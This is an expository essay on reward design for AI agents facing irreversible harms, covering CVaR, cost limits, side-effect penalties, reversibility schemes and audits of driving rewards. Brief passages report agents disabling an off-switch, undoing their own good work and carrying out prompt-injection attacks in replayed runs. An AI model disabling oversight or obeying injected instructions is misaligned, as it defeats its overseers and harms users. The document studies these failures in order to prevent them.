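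One remedy is to hold the agent to its original plan, which requires it to keep track of its past rewards. In the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, for a given b, the agent minimises its expected shortfall below b, so it must know how much more reward it needs to reach b. Wang, Kallus and Sun (2023), in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR*, call this amount the remaining budget, and it is all the agent needs to know about its past rewards. Muni and colleagues explain that in the classical version of this method, the learning signal arrives only at the end of the run. Their own version spreads it over the steps.

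An agent that is certain to finish below the budget b minimises its shortfall by maximising expected reward, so a run of bad luck makes it less cautious. An agent far enough above b has no reason for caution. For example, if b is 1 and the agent has already earned 5, a harm with a penalty of 3 leaves its total at 2, so its shortfall is still zero. A developer can prevent earlier successes from offsetting harm in this way by applying CVaR to harm alone instead of to the sum of harms and successes.

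Nested CVaR avoids changes of plan but can make an agent extremely cautious. In another of Gagne and Dayan's examples, the agent loses 5 only if four things go wrong in a row, each with a 10% chance, so the initial chance of losing is 1 in 10,000. Nested CVaR at 0.1 counts only the worst tenth of possibilities at each stage, which is always the branch where things go wrong. It therefore values the gamble at −5, and the agent accepts a certain loss of 4 to avoid it.

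Gagne and Dayan also simulated an agent on a grid with a reward of 3 for reaching a goal on one side, a penalty of 2 for taking an exit on the other and a penalty of 15 for falling into a drop along the bottom. Moves towards the goal were twice as likely to slip downwards. At α = 0.18, the agent that kept to its original plan headed for the goal from every square, even beside the drop. The agent with nested CVaR quit at once. An agent that recalculated static CVaR at each step set out for the goal but turned back if it slipped.

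Nested CVaRs are also hard to interpret, because they depend on the order in which random outcomes occur. *RA-PbRL* (2024) gives an example of two policies with identical distributions of total reward. Both have a static CVaR of 0.41, but their nested CVaRs are 0.33 and 0.36.

Whichever form a developer chooses, few runs fall in the tail. The usual training method collects a batch of runs and learns only from the worst fraction α. According to Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, α is often between 1% and 5%. At 5%, a group of 64 attempts leaves about three to learn from. Wang and colleagues prove that better algorithms cannot fully make up for a small tail. In the hardest cases, a learner's total loss from not knowing the best policy grows at least in proportion to 1/√α. When α falls from 10% to 1%, the learner needs ten times as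 many runs to keep the average loss per run the same.

A method that learns only from bad runs can also miss good strategies, a problem Greenberg and colleagues call blindness to success. They show this in a maze whose target is worth 16 points. The short route passes through a zone that has a guard 20% of the time, and the guard takes an average of 32 points. The long route avoids the guard but takes more steps, each of which loses a point. The short route scores higher on average, but the long route scores higher in the worst 5% of runs. The standard CVaR method never learned the long route, because runs that took it were not among the worst 5% it learned from.

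CVaR is also harder to train on when the reward has only a few levels. Suppose the agent runs the 80/20 command in every task and α is 0.1. Every run in the worst tenth earns −H, and this remains true if the agent improves slightly, so that harm falls from 20% to 19%. CVaR doesn't change, so training gets no signal that the agent has improved. Greenberg and colleagues begin training at α = 1 and lower it gradually, while oversampling difficult conditions such as mazes with a guard. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) still treats wasted data and blindness to success as open problems, and proposes an extra training term that uses all the runs.

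### Limits on average cost

A cost limit leaves expected reward as the objective. Each run now produces two numbers, a reward for the task and a cost for any harm. For language models, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, state the problem in this form:

maximise average reward, subject to average cost ≤ d

In *Benchmarking safe exploration in deep reinforcement learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei proposed constraints of this kind as the standard way to formalise safe exploration. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) argue in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that designing a reward by hand is counter-intuitive and takes several attempts, while a designer can state a limit directly and let training find the weights.

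Training usually finds them with a Lagrange multiplier, written λ. The agent maximises

reward − λ × (cost − d)

while the training algorithm raises λ if average cost is above d and lowers it, though never below zero, if average cost is under d. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) describes λ as a learned penalty coefficient. If each harm has a cost of 1, λ plays the part of H. The term λd is the same whatever the agent does, so it doesn't affect the agent's choices.

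For the 80/20 command, a limit of 0.05 allows an average of one harm in twenty tasks. If the agent always runs the command, the harm rate is 0.2 and λ rises. Once λ passes 4, the break-even penalty at these odds, the agent does better by not running it. The harm rate then drops to zero, λ falls back below 4, and the agent starts running the command again. The best policy within the limit runs the command in a quarter of tasks. No fixed penalty would reliably produce this policy, because the agent would always run the command at a penalty below 4, never run it above 4, and be indifferent at exactly 4.

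This back-and-forth also occurs in practice. *Responsive Safety* reports oscillations in the standard method and damps them with techniques from control engineering. *Model-based Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian* (2021) reports that fixed penalties are no easier to tune, because small ones lead to serious violations and large ones to rapid oscillations and frequent violations.

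With a multiplier, the designer chooses d instead of H. If there is only one kind of harm, d is a rate, such as one destroyed dataset per thousand tasks. Most people would probably find that easier to judge than how many cleared disks a dataset is worth. But the penalty that a given d implies depends on the mix of tasks.

Suppose that three kinds of task are equally common, and that their commands do harm 1%, 5% and 20% of the time and otherwise succeed. With a limit of d = 0.02, the agent does best to run the 1% and 5% commands, which use up the limit exactly, and refuse the 20% ones. Any fixed penalty between 4 and 19 would lead to the same choices. If instead 95% of tasks have a 1% risk and 5% have a 20% risk, the agent can run every command with an average risk of 0.0195. The limit no longer binds, λ falls to zero, and the agent runs the 20% commands it previously refused. A designer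 who chose the limit for the original tasks might not expect this change.

When there is more than one kind of harm, each kind must be weighted by its severity. If deleting a log file and deleting a customer database both count as 1 unit of harm, the agent can stay within its limit by deleting one fewer log file for each database it deletes.

### What an average limit permits

Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, of which 999 are harmless and have a cost of 0, and one is severely harmful and has a cost of 100. The average cost is 0.1, so the model satisfies a limit of 0.1. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) gives the general bound that, when no cost is negative, the average over the worst fraction ε is at most the overall average divided by ε. With an average of 0.1 and ε = 0.001, the bound is 100, and this model reaches it because the worst 0.1% of its outputs is the one harmful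 output.

Harmless outputs can offset harmful ones even more when costs can be negative. Some cost models score harmful outputs above zero and harmless ones below it. If 999 outputs score −0.1 each and one scores 99, the average is −0.0009, which satisfies a limit of zero.

Similar offsets can occur during training and within a single run. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (2024) describes a cancellation effect, in which a learner alternates between exceeding the limit and staying well below it, so its net violation is zero. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (2023) describes how small costs at some steps can offset a huge one at another. It therefore adds up only the excess at each step, so low costs elsewhere can't cancel it.

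Pandit and colleagues object that the multiplier method guarantees the limit only on average over training iterations, so the model that developers release may still exceed it. They return to a fixed penalty, but apply it only to the amount by which average cost exceeds d. For rewards between 0 and 1, their theorem implies that a penalty of 100 keeps the excess to at most 0.01. They acknowledge that this still limits the average and not each response, so it would not rule out the one output in 1,000. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) proposes a high-confidence version that trains against a pessimistic estimate of average cost. This protects against underestimating the average, but it still does not limit the cost of each response.

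A more direct response is to limit the CVaR of the cost, as Chow and Ghavamzadeh did with a multiplier in 2014. For costs, the worst fraction is the one with the highest costs. In the example with 999 zeros, the worst tenth contains the output with a cost of 100 and 99 outputs with a cost of 0, so CVaR at 0.1 is 1, ten times the average. Whenever the probability of harm is below α and all other outputs have a cost of 0, CVaR is the average divided by α. A CVaR limit then has the same effect as a stricter limit on the average, much as CVaR on rewards had the same effect as a larger penalty.

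The two limits differ more when other outputs also have costs. In the example with negative costs, the average cost of the worst tenth of outputs is (99 − 99 × 0.1)/100 = 0.89, so the model fails a CVaR limit of zero, though it passed the limit on average cost. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, propose this kind of check for agents trained under average limits, calling a policy tail-safe only if the average cost of its worst 10% of episodes is within the safety budget.

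### Arguments over tail objectives

The usual argument for tail objectives is that some failures are rare and disastrous. Muni and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that shortens its average journey by accepting a small chance of a collision. This is a good reason to consider more than the average, but CVaR at the usual levels may still give too little weight to very rare harms. Suppose an action has a one-in-a-million chance of a harm with a penalty of 1,000. At α = 0.1, its CVaR is 1 − 0.000001 × 1,001/0.1, or about 0.99, almost the same as for an action with no risk, because the worst tenth of cases consists almost entirely of successes, which offset the harm. To make the agent avoid the action, a designer would have to raise the penalty H to about 100,000 or lower α to about 0.001. At that α, the agent would learn from only one run in a thousand, and only about one in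 a thousand of those would contain the harm.

Uncertainty about the odds seems to me a stronger justification, and it rests on an exact result. 

CVaR equals the lowest expected value an adversary could produce by changing the probabilities, if the adversary can multiply each one by at most 1/α and they must still add up to 1 (Godbout and Durand, 2025, *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*). At α = 0.1, the adversary can raise a 5% chance of harm to 50%. With H = 1, that makes the command an even bet, which is why the break-even probability in the table is 95%.

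The overconfident agent discussed earlier put its chance of success at 95% when the true figure was 80%, with a penalty of 9. CVaR at α = 0.25 raises the agent's estimated chance of harm from 5% to 20%, which is the true figure. The command's value is then −1, so the agent stops. But CVaR protects only against underestimating the chance of harm by a factor of up to 1/α, which is 4 here. If the agent put its chance of success at 99.9%, CVaR would raise the chance of harm from 0.1% to only 0.4%, and the agent would go ahead. If the agent had never thought of the harm and gave it a probability of zero, the probability would stay at zero for any α.

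Critics can reply that α is as arbitrary as the penalty. With H = 1, moving α from 5% to 1% raises the equivalent penalty from 39 to 199, and the theory gives no reason to prefer either level. Defenders can answer that people can at least picture "the worst run in twenty", and Godbout and Durand note that banking regulators already rely on CVaR. But someone also has to decide what counts as a run. Suppose a command works 90% of the time, with H = 1 and α = 0.1. For a single use, CVaR is −1, so the agent should stop. For the total of a hundred independent uses, CVaR is roughly 70, because good and bad luck largely cancel out. A developer whose agent runs millions of unrelated tasks might reasonably prefer to apply CVaR to the total over many tasks. That choice is harder to defend if one bug could affect every server at once, or if each harm falls on a different customer.

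Adding CVaR can also count the same concern twice. If the designer has already set H to the number of successes they think one harm is worth, any α below 1 makes the agent refuse actions that the designer considers worthwhile. With H = 20 and α = 0.1, the agent behaves as if the penalty were 209. That is excessive if H is accurate. A safety margin makes more sense if H is a guess, although in this simple gamble the designer could get the same margin by raising H.

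Ignoring outcomes above the tail, as CVaR does, is harder to justify. The example command works 70% of the time, fails harmlessly 25% of the time and destroys data 5% of the time. At α = 0.1, the worst tenth of cases is half harm and half harmless failure, so CVaR is −H/2. An agent that maximises CVaR therefore prefers stopping at any penalty above zero, even if success is worth 1,000. With success worth 1, an agent that maximises expected reward would run the command at any penalty below 14.

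A designer can soften this by combining the average and the CVaR. With equal weights, the combined objective for this command is 0.35 − 0.275H, so the agent runs it when the penalty H is below about 1.3. Such mixtures are spectral risk measures, which weight the whole range of outcomes and give worse ones at least as much weight as better ones. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) uses this family, which includes the plain average and CVaR as special cases, to let developers adjust a language model's risk aversion. Spectral measures can account for outcomes that CVaR ignores, but the designer has to choose a whole curve of weights instead of a single α.

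Chittepu and colleagues start from a stricter condition, that a trained model should be no more likely than a reference model to exceed any given level of cost. This depends only on the order of the costs, not their sizes, like the comparisons between gambles that a ranking alone can settle. It leaves many pairs of models unranked, so they relax it and measure how far the trained model's costs are below the reference model's at each point of the distribution. The relaxed condition counts improvements without subtracting deteriorations, so a model could satisfy it with much lower costs on ordinary outputs and higher costs on its worst ones. The size of those improvements again depends on the numbers assigned to each harm.

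## Theory: actions that cannot be undone

Deleting the only copy of a file destroys the data and removes the chance to act on anything learned later. If a colleague asks for the file an hour afterwards, the agent can hand it over only if it has waited.

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, analysed this loss for decisions such as whether to build on a natural area. A planner who expects to learn more should approve an irreversible project only if its expected benefits exceed its costs by at least the option value of waiting. This value exists even for a planner who is not averse to risk, so it also applies to an agent that simply maximises expected reward.

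### What a check is worth

Suppose that before running the 80/20 server command, the agent can check whether anybody needs the data, which lowers its reward by 0.1. If somebody does, it stops and earns 0 for the task. Checking first is therefore worth 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 whatever the penalty H, while acting at once is worth 0.8 − 0.2H.

| Penalty H | Act at once | Check first | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
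| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 20 | −3.2 | 0.7 | 0 |

When the agent can check first, acting at once stops being the best choice at a penalty of 0.5 instead of 4. At a penalty of 3, running the command immediately has an expected value of 0.2, while checking first has an expected value of 0.7. An agent that compared running the command only with stopping would run it, and its expected value would be 0.5 lower than if it had checked.

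The check also makes the exact penalty matter much less. Both the mild schedule (H = 1) and the severe one (H = 20) now favour checking.

That agreement depends on a reliable check. If the check misses one harm in ten, checking first is worth 0.7 − 0.02H. Checking is then the best choice for penalties between about 0.56 and 35, and above 35 stopping without checking is better. A designer with an imperfect check therefore still has to decide whether one harm counts as much as 10 successes or 100.

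### When the agent can repair the harm

Now suppose there is no check, but the agent can undo the harm at a cost of u, for example by restoring a backup. Acting first and repairing any harm is worth 0.8 − 0.2u. This beats a check worth 0.7 as long as u is below 0.5. The penalty H no longer appears, because an agent that can repair the harm for less than H will do so. (Whether models really take more risks when told that an action is reversible is a matter for behaviour tests.)

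Developers can sometimes arrange this kind of repair in advance. If making a backup subtracts 0.02 from the reward on every run and restoring it subtracts 0.2, acting first is worth 0.8 − 0.02 − 0.04 = 0.74, slightly more than checking.

The calculation assumes that somebody notices the harm in time. With H = 20 and a repair cost of 0.2, suppose the agent notices 95% of harms while the backup still exists. The average cost of a harm is 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 20 = 1.19, which is above 0.5, so the agent should check first after all. Acting first is better only if the agent notices more than about 98.5% of harms in time.

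Irreversible harm also limits what developers can learn from their mistakes. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) describes reward design as a repeated process in which designers watch the agent, correct the reward and try again. If the agent has already broken expensive equipment, the correction comes too late. A developer who sets H at 1 and later decides it should have been 20 can retrain the agent but cannot get the datasets back.

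### Penalties for side effects

No developer can list everything an agent might ruin. A side-effect penalty tries to avoid the need for a list by measuring how much an action changes what the agent could do afterwards. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the general form:

total reward = task reward − β × deviation from a baseline

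The simplest measure of deviation is whether the agent can still get back to the baseline. It gives the maximum of 1 for any irreversible change, so breaking a hundred vases gets the same penalty as breaking one. Relative reachability is a finer measure. It calculates how much harder each possible state of the environment is to reach than it would have been from the baseline, counting any state that is easier to reach as zero, and averages the results over all states.

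Suppose a server has ten files that the agent can delete but not restore. At the start, the agent can reach all 1,024 combinations of present and missing files. Deleting one file puts half of them out of reach, for a deviation of 0.5. Deleting a second file adds 0.25, and deleting the tenth adds less than 0.001. The measure increases with the amount of damage, but it adds almost no penalty for deleting the last file. It also gives a log file the same value as a customer database. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting some states more heavily, which requires deciding how much each state matters.

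Attainable utility preservation (AUP), proposed by Turner and colleagues, measures an action's effect on goals instead of states. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions. For each one, the agent estimates how much reward it could collect in future if it took the action and if it did nothing. The penalty is the sum of the absolute differences, divided by the total for doing nothing and multiplied by a coefficient λ. Suppose doing nothing leaves 10 points attainable on each of two auxiliary goals, and the action changes this to 4 and 13. The differences are 6 and 3, which add up to 9, and dividing by the total of 20 gives 0.45. At λ = 0.67, the default in Turner and colleagues' experiments, the penalty is about 0.3.

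The auxiliary goals don't have to resemble what the designer cares about. In small grid worlds, Turner and colleagues generated them at random, and as few as five were enough to prevent side effects. Their penalty counts gains as well as losses in the agent's ability to pursue these goals, because an agent that disables its off-switch becomes better able to pursue almost any goal. Krakovna and colleagues found that agents penalized only for losses did disable the switch when the baseline was a world in which the agent had never acted.

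Every such penalty depends on its baseline:

- *The starting state.* The agent has a reason to prevent changes that other people make. In one test by Krakovna and colleagues, it took sushi off a conveyor belt so that a customer could not eat it.
- *A world in which the agent never acted.* The agent has a reason to reverse its own good work. It rescued a vase from the belt, collected the reward, and put the vase back to break.
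- *Doing nothing for one step.* The agent compares each action with a pause at that moment. This removed both problems, though the agent has to look ahead to catch delayed effects.

The step-by-step baseline has its own flaw, which Krakovna and colleagues illustrate with a car on a winding road. If the driver does nothing, the car crashes, so there is no penalty for spilling coffee in it. Similarly, if doing nothing about a nearly full disk lets the database crash and lose its data, an action that loses the same data carries no penalty for that loss.

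With any of these choices, the designer must still set the coefficient β. Krakovna and colleagues want an agent that walks around a vase but still breaks eggs for an omelette. Suppose that breaking the vase and breaking the eggs each produce a deviation of 0.2, the shortcut through the vase saves 1 point, and the omelette earns 50 points. Then β must be above 5 to protect the vase and below 250 to allow the omelette. This range is wide only because the omelette earns so much more than the shortcut saves. If the shortcut also saved 50 points, no β could protect the vase and still allow the omelette.

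Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of β from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that scored best on a hidden measure of what the designer wanted. A developer who had such a measure for a real agent could use it as the reward instead. In AUP, finishing the task ended the run and made every auxiliary goal unattainable, so it incurred the full penalty of λ. The task reward was 1, so the agent never finished when λ was above 1. Turner and colleagues suggest lowering λ until the agent starts to do useful work. This finds the most cautious setting at which the agent is still useful, but that setting may still not be cautious enough. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, object that AUP offers no principled way to choose λ. They instead raise it after bad outcomes and lower it after safe ones to meet a target rate of harm.

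### Learning to go back

An agent can also learn from experience which actions it can reverse. Krakovna and colleagues describe one such method, *Leave No Trace* (Eysenbach and colleagues, 2017), in which the agent learns a reset policy that earns reward for returning to states like those where the agent started. The agent uses what it has learned to judge whether it could get back after an action, and refuses the action if its estimate is too low.

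This makes reversibility a constraint that no reward can override, so the agent would never make the omelette. The designer no longer needs β but has to choose a cut-off. If the estimate is a probability and the cut-off is 90%, the agent accepts a one-in-ten chance of being unable to return, whether it could lose a log file or a database. The agent also has to learn which states it cannot leave, partly by getting stuck in them. That is tolerable in a test environment that developers can restore, but not on a live server.

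### Sorting actions by how an agent can undo them

Three schemes label an agent's tools in advance. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) uses the labels to help an agent adapt when the user changes the request halfway through. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) uses them to decide when an agent needs approval. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) blocks any call that its software cannot find a good enough way to undo.

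| What it takes to undo the action | Zhai and colleagues | Waghmare and Sufi | Kang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, as nothing changed | Idempotent | R0: act | Not scored |
| An exact undo | Reversible | R1: act, then notify | Tiers 1 and 2: score up to 1 |
| A remedy at a limited cost | Compensable | R2: ask, or use an approved budget | Tier 3: lower score |
| Outside help or unlimited effort | No separate class | R3: ask each time | No separate tier |
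| No remedy exists | Irreversible | R4: never act alone | Tiers 4 and 5: score 0 |

The rows are roughly bands of the repair cost u, and they do not measure H, the harm if nobody repairs the damage. Deleting an unwanted log file and deleting a customer database can both be irreversible, but losing the database usually does more harm. Waghmare and Sufi therefore say that their classes do not replace an assessment of severity.

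Zhai and colleagues argue that "an agent's flexibility is bounded by its reversibility". If a new instruction conflicts with a compensable action that the agent has already taken, some cost is unavoidable. If it conflicts with an irreversible one, the agent cannot fully satisfy the instruction. This follows directly from the definitions, and it means that a better planner cannot reduce these costs once the action has been taken. Developers have to add ways of undoing actions, or have the agent put off irreversible steps to keep its options open.

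Their agent handles a changed request by finding the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with it. It goes back to just before that action, undoes what it can of the later work, and makes a new plan. They tested this on StreamBench, a set of simulated tasks such as planning an event. With DeepSeek-V3, the method scored 3.07 out of 5 for quality, close to the 3.17 for undoing everything and starting again. It threw away 0.78 completed steps per run, compared with 11.41 for starting again. Each changed request conflicted with a compensable action, so the results apply to sent emails and cancelled bookings but much less to permanent losses.

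Waghmare and Sufi call an action restorable only if a complete record of the earlier state exists, the agent has the authority to write that state back, and nobody outside has seen or acted on the change. Their software looks up each call in a registry of 536 tools, takes the call's arguments into account, and treats unknown calls as irreversible. The registry's labels are uncertain. When Sufi reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the registry, and 67 were stricter.

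They also replayed recorded runs to see where their rule would have asked for approval. In 29 runs, malicious instructions in content the agent read had led to a successful attack that they could trace to a particular action. Their rule would have paused all 29 actions, while a simpler rule based on whether a tool reads or writes would have paused 18. Their rule would have paused the other 11 because it treats web requests as a possible way to leak data. On 1,209 runs without attacks, both rules would have asked for approval about 1.6 times per run.

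The most useful experiments for the theory concern undo commands. In eight cases, an agent edited a file, a person then edited the same file, and Waghmare and Sufi restored the saved copy. This removed the agent's mistake but also erased the person's work every time. A method that merged the versions kept the later work when the edits were in different paragraphs and left the decision to a human when they overlapped. The repair cost u therefore includes any work other people have built on the changed state, and it can grow while a mistake goes unnoticed.

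POLAR scores how reversible an action is. For each tool, people record which other tools reverse or compensate for it and how much is lost. The software then searches for a sequence of calls that would undo the proposed action. The sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and POLAR blocks the action if that score is below 0.80.

Scoring by the weakest step ignores how losses add up, so ten bookings that each carry a cancellation fee score the same as one. The choice of cut-off also affects how many decisions have an option that passes. In a log of airline tasks, every decision had at least one passing option at a cut-off of 0.50, but only 37% did at 0.80 and 18% at 0.85. The cut-off also stays the same however valuable the task is.

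Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. Average task reward rose in eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. It often fell in the shop, where POLAR blocked returns and exchanges that customers may legitimately have wanted. GPT-OSS-120B's reward there dropped from 0.455 to 0.213. In a separate test on the airline tasks, the full scheme raised reward by 0.080, while a version that blocked nearly every change raised it by 0.087. The airline gains may come from blocking changes in general rather than from identifying the ones the agent could not undo. Task reward also doesn't measure how much harm POLAR prevented.

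### Testing the risk scores 0, 1 and 4

Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, go further in using numbers. Their software decides which tools an agent can see at each step. It gives low-risk tools a score of 0, medium-risk tools 1 and high-risk tools, including irreversible ones, 4. It then looks for the sequence of tools with the lowest total cost:

cost = number of steps + λ × sum of risk scores

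The default λ is 2. Iyer and Babu write that the order of the scores and a "super-linear" gap between them matter, not the specific value of 4. A gap is super-linear if the step from medium to high is larger than the step from low to medium. This is meant to ensure that the software never chooses one irreversible action over a chain of reversible ones of limited length.

With the default settings, one irreversible step has a total penalty of 1 + 2 × 4 = 9. A low-risk step has a total penalty of 1, so nine of them equal the irreversible step and ten exceed it. A medium-risk step has a total penalty of 1 + 2 × 1 = 3, so three equal it and four exceed it. The chain length at which the software switches to the irreversible action depends on the number chosen for high risk, even though all the scores below keep the same order and a super-linear gap.

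| High-risk score (λ = 2) | Cost of one irreversible step | Low-risk chain that loses to it | Medium-risk chain that loses to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 8 steps | 3 steps |
| 4 | 9 | 10 steps | 4 steps |
| 5 | 11 | 12 steps | 4 steps |
| 100 | 201 | 202 steps | 68 steps |

Iyer and Babu say they chose 4 because it is the smallest whole number that makes the penalty for one high-risk step larger than the total penalty for two medium-risk steps. But that total is 2, so 3 would also be enough.

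They also claim that changing the high-risk score makes no difference if λ changes to compensate, because only the product of the two matters. That is true when every step of the safer route is low-risk, but λ also multiplies the medium-risk score, so changing it can change the choice when the safer route has medium-risk steps. For example, if the product stays at 8, an irreversible step always costs 9, but the cost of three medium-risk steps depends on λ. With a high-risk score of 3 and λ = 8/3, the three steps cost 11 and the software picks the irreversible one. With a score of 4 and λ = 2, the two routes tie. With a score of 5 and λ = 1.6, the three steps cost 7.8 and the software picks them.

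Their formula for a sufficient λ has the same limitation. It divides the number of extra steps on the safer route by 4, which assumes that those steps carry no risk. By this formula, λ = 1.25 is enough to justify a safer route with five extra steps. But four medium-risk steps have a total penalty of 4 + 4λ, while one irreversible step has a total penalty of 1 + 4λ. The irreversible step's total is lower by 3 at every λ, so raising λ does not prevent it from being chosen.

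The claim therefore holds only in a weak sense. There is always some bound on the length of the safer chain, but its value depends on the numbers. No route in Iyer and Babu's benchmark has more than six steps, so at λ = 2 a low-risk route always beats one with an irreversible shortcut.

Little of the safety in the benchmark results came from the risk scores. The software also hides every medium-risk or high-risk tool until a trusted step authorises it, for example by confirming an email's recipient. With this rule, it never showed the agent an unauthorised risky tool at any λ that Iyer and Babu tried. A λ of 0.5 lowered task success from 100% to 89%, because the software chose forbidden shortcuts and then blocked them. Across seven language models, the rate of high-risk calls under attack was 25% with a filter that ignored risk and zero with the full method. It returned to 25% when attackers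 could forge the authorisation. Iyer and Babu wrote the test tasks themselves, but the results suggest that a required confirmation can make the risk scores much less critical.

### A larger penalty, a required check or a ban

Developers can raise the penalty for an irreversible harm and leave the decision to the agent, require a check before the action, or forbid the action. The table shows the expected value of each option for H = 20 and a check that subtracts 0.1 from the reward. In the two penalty columns, the agent can only run the command or stop. The overconfident agent believes that the command is 99.9% safe in every row.

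| Situation | Penalty, accurate agent | Penalty, overconfident agent | Required check | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% safe, perfect check | 0 | −3.2 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 99.9% safe, perfect check | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 80% safe, check misses half of harms | 0 | −3.2 | −1.3 | 0 |

Relying on the penalty works best when the agent judges the chance of harm well and most uses of the command are safe. The agent can then be cautious only in the few uses that need it, while a required check reduces the reward for every use by 0.1. At a penalty of 20, the check is worthwhile only if the chance of harm is above 0.5%. The penalty also has to affect what the agent learns, which is difficult when destructive commands rarely do damage in training.

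A required check is better than an optional one when the agent may be overconfident. An agent that puts the chance of harm at 0.1% expects a check to save it 0.001 × 20 = 0.02 on average, so it would not voluntarily give up 0.1 for one. A rule built into the surrounding software applies regardless of that estimate, but its benefit still depends on the quality of the check. A person who approves requests without reading them catches few harms, and a reviewer could easily fall into that habit at 1.6 requests per run. In the last row of the table, the agent treats approval as permission to go ahead, and the half-blind check leaves it worse off than a ban would.

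A ban suits harms that are severe and hard to detect beforehand, if developers can list the dangerous actions and the agent has another way to do its job. For example, an agent that clears temporary files rarely needs permission to drop a production database. But a ban also blocks every legitimate use of the action, as POLAR's refusals in the shop illustrate. Banning one command achieves little if the agent can get the same effect with another.

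All three treatments can go wrong when waiting can itself cause irreversible harm. Suppose the server's owner takes an hour to answer, and there is a 10% chance that the disk fills up in that hour and destroys data, with the same penalty H. Suppose also that running the command at once would remove this danger. Checking first is then worth 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1H − 0.1 = 0.62 − 0.1H, and acting at once is better for any H below 1.8, up from 0.5. If the chance of losing data during the wait is 20%, acting at once is better at every penalty, because waiting is just as likely to do harm and the check also reduces the payoff by 0.1.

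A schedule that penalises only the harm an agent causes by acting would leave out the harm from waiting. The agent would wait, incur no penalty and let the database fail. Raising H would only strengthen its preference for waiting. Applying the same penalty to harm from waiting corrects the comparison, but the agent then needs a reasonable estimate of both risks. Where delays are dangerous, developers can also give the agent a reversible stopgap, such as permission to pause the job that is filling the disk. If pausing does little harm and the agent can resume the job at any time, it can pause the job at once and still ask before it deletes anything.

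## Audits of published reward functions

An auditor can work out how much risk a reward function makes worthwhile from its written numbers, without training an agent. The auditor chooses a safe outcome that the agent can get for certain and a gamble that ends in either success or harm, then adds up the rewards the agent would collect in each case. If the totals are S for success, B for the safe outcome and A for harm, the two options have equal value when

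B = pS + (1 − p)A

Solving for p gives the break-even chance of success, and the usual rescaling gives the penalty:

p = (B − A) / (S − A)

H = (B − A) / (S − B)

This p is the indifference probability from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, calculated from the reward instead of from a designer's answers.

Knox and colleagues used the method on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars. They collected 19 papers, including every one they could find at the leading robotics and machine-learning venues, and studied ten closely. This took a lot of correspondence, because only one of the ten papers fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and rules for ending a drive. In another, collisions appeared impossible, which left nine rewards to audit.

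### Crashing compared with staying parked

For each reward function, Knox and colleagues estimated the total reward in three cases: a complete trip, a trip that goes well until the car crashes halfway, and a car that never moves. For the moving car, they assumed no avoidable penalties and generous values for speed. They assumed a route of 1 km where a paper did not specify one.

| Driving task | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Complete trip | Break-even chance of success |
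|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving through a crowd | −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 | 96.2% |
| Left turn at an intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 | 83.5% |
| Roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 | None |
| Town driving, original CARLA reward | 501 | 0 | 1,003 | None |
| Town driving, learner first imitates people | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 | None |
| Town driving with a motion planner | 174.8 | −3,711 | 549.6 | None |
| Town driving along a computed path | 599 | 25 | 1,200 | None |
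| Highway | 673.9 | 0 | 1,357.9 | None |
| Racing game | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 | None |

(The appendix by Knox and colleagues prints −515.71 for a crash in the crowd. That is the sum without the part of the penalty that depends on speed. Their break-even figure fits −2,342, which includes it.)

In seven of the nine papers, the crash scores higher than staying parked, so an agent choosing between the two would choose the crash even if it were certain to happen. One of the seven is about a racing game, which Knox and colleagues say should not be judged by the standards of real roads, and excluding it leaves six of eight. They did not calculate totals for the other nine papers, but after reading their reward functions, they expected a similar proportion to have the same fault.

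The fault comes mostly from rewards for progress. In six of the seven, a car that crashes halfway receives between 47% and 50% of the total for a complete trip, so the collision itself hardly counts. The original reward for CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, gives 1 for each metre towards the goal and subtracts 0.00002 for total collision damage. It subtracts 2, or 100,000 times as much, for drifting fully into the other lane. In the roundabout, a collision subtracts 10, which a car at 5 metres per second regains in about a fifth of a second.

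The rewards for the left turn, the roundabout and the highway all subtract 10 for a collision, but only the left-turn reward gives a crash a lower score than staying parked. The collision penalty alone therefore doesn't show how strict a reward is.

Even for the left-turn reward, H is only about 5, although the rewards of 1 for success and −10 for a collision suggest about 10. The car also loses 0.01 every 0.2 seconds, so it loses 1 if it stays parked until the 20-second limit but only 0.2 if it completes the turn in four seconds. Completing the turn therefore scores 1.8 more than parking, and crashing scores 9.1 less, so H is 9.1/1.8.

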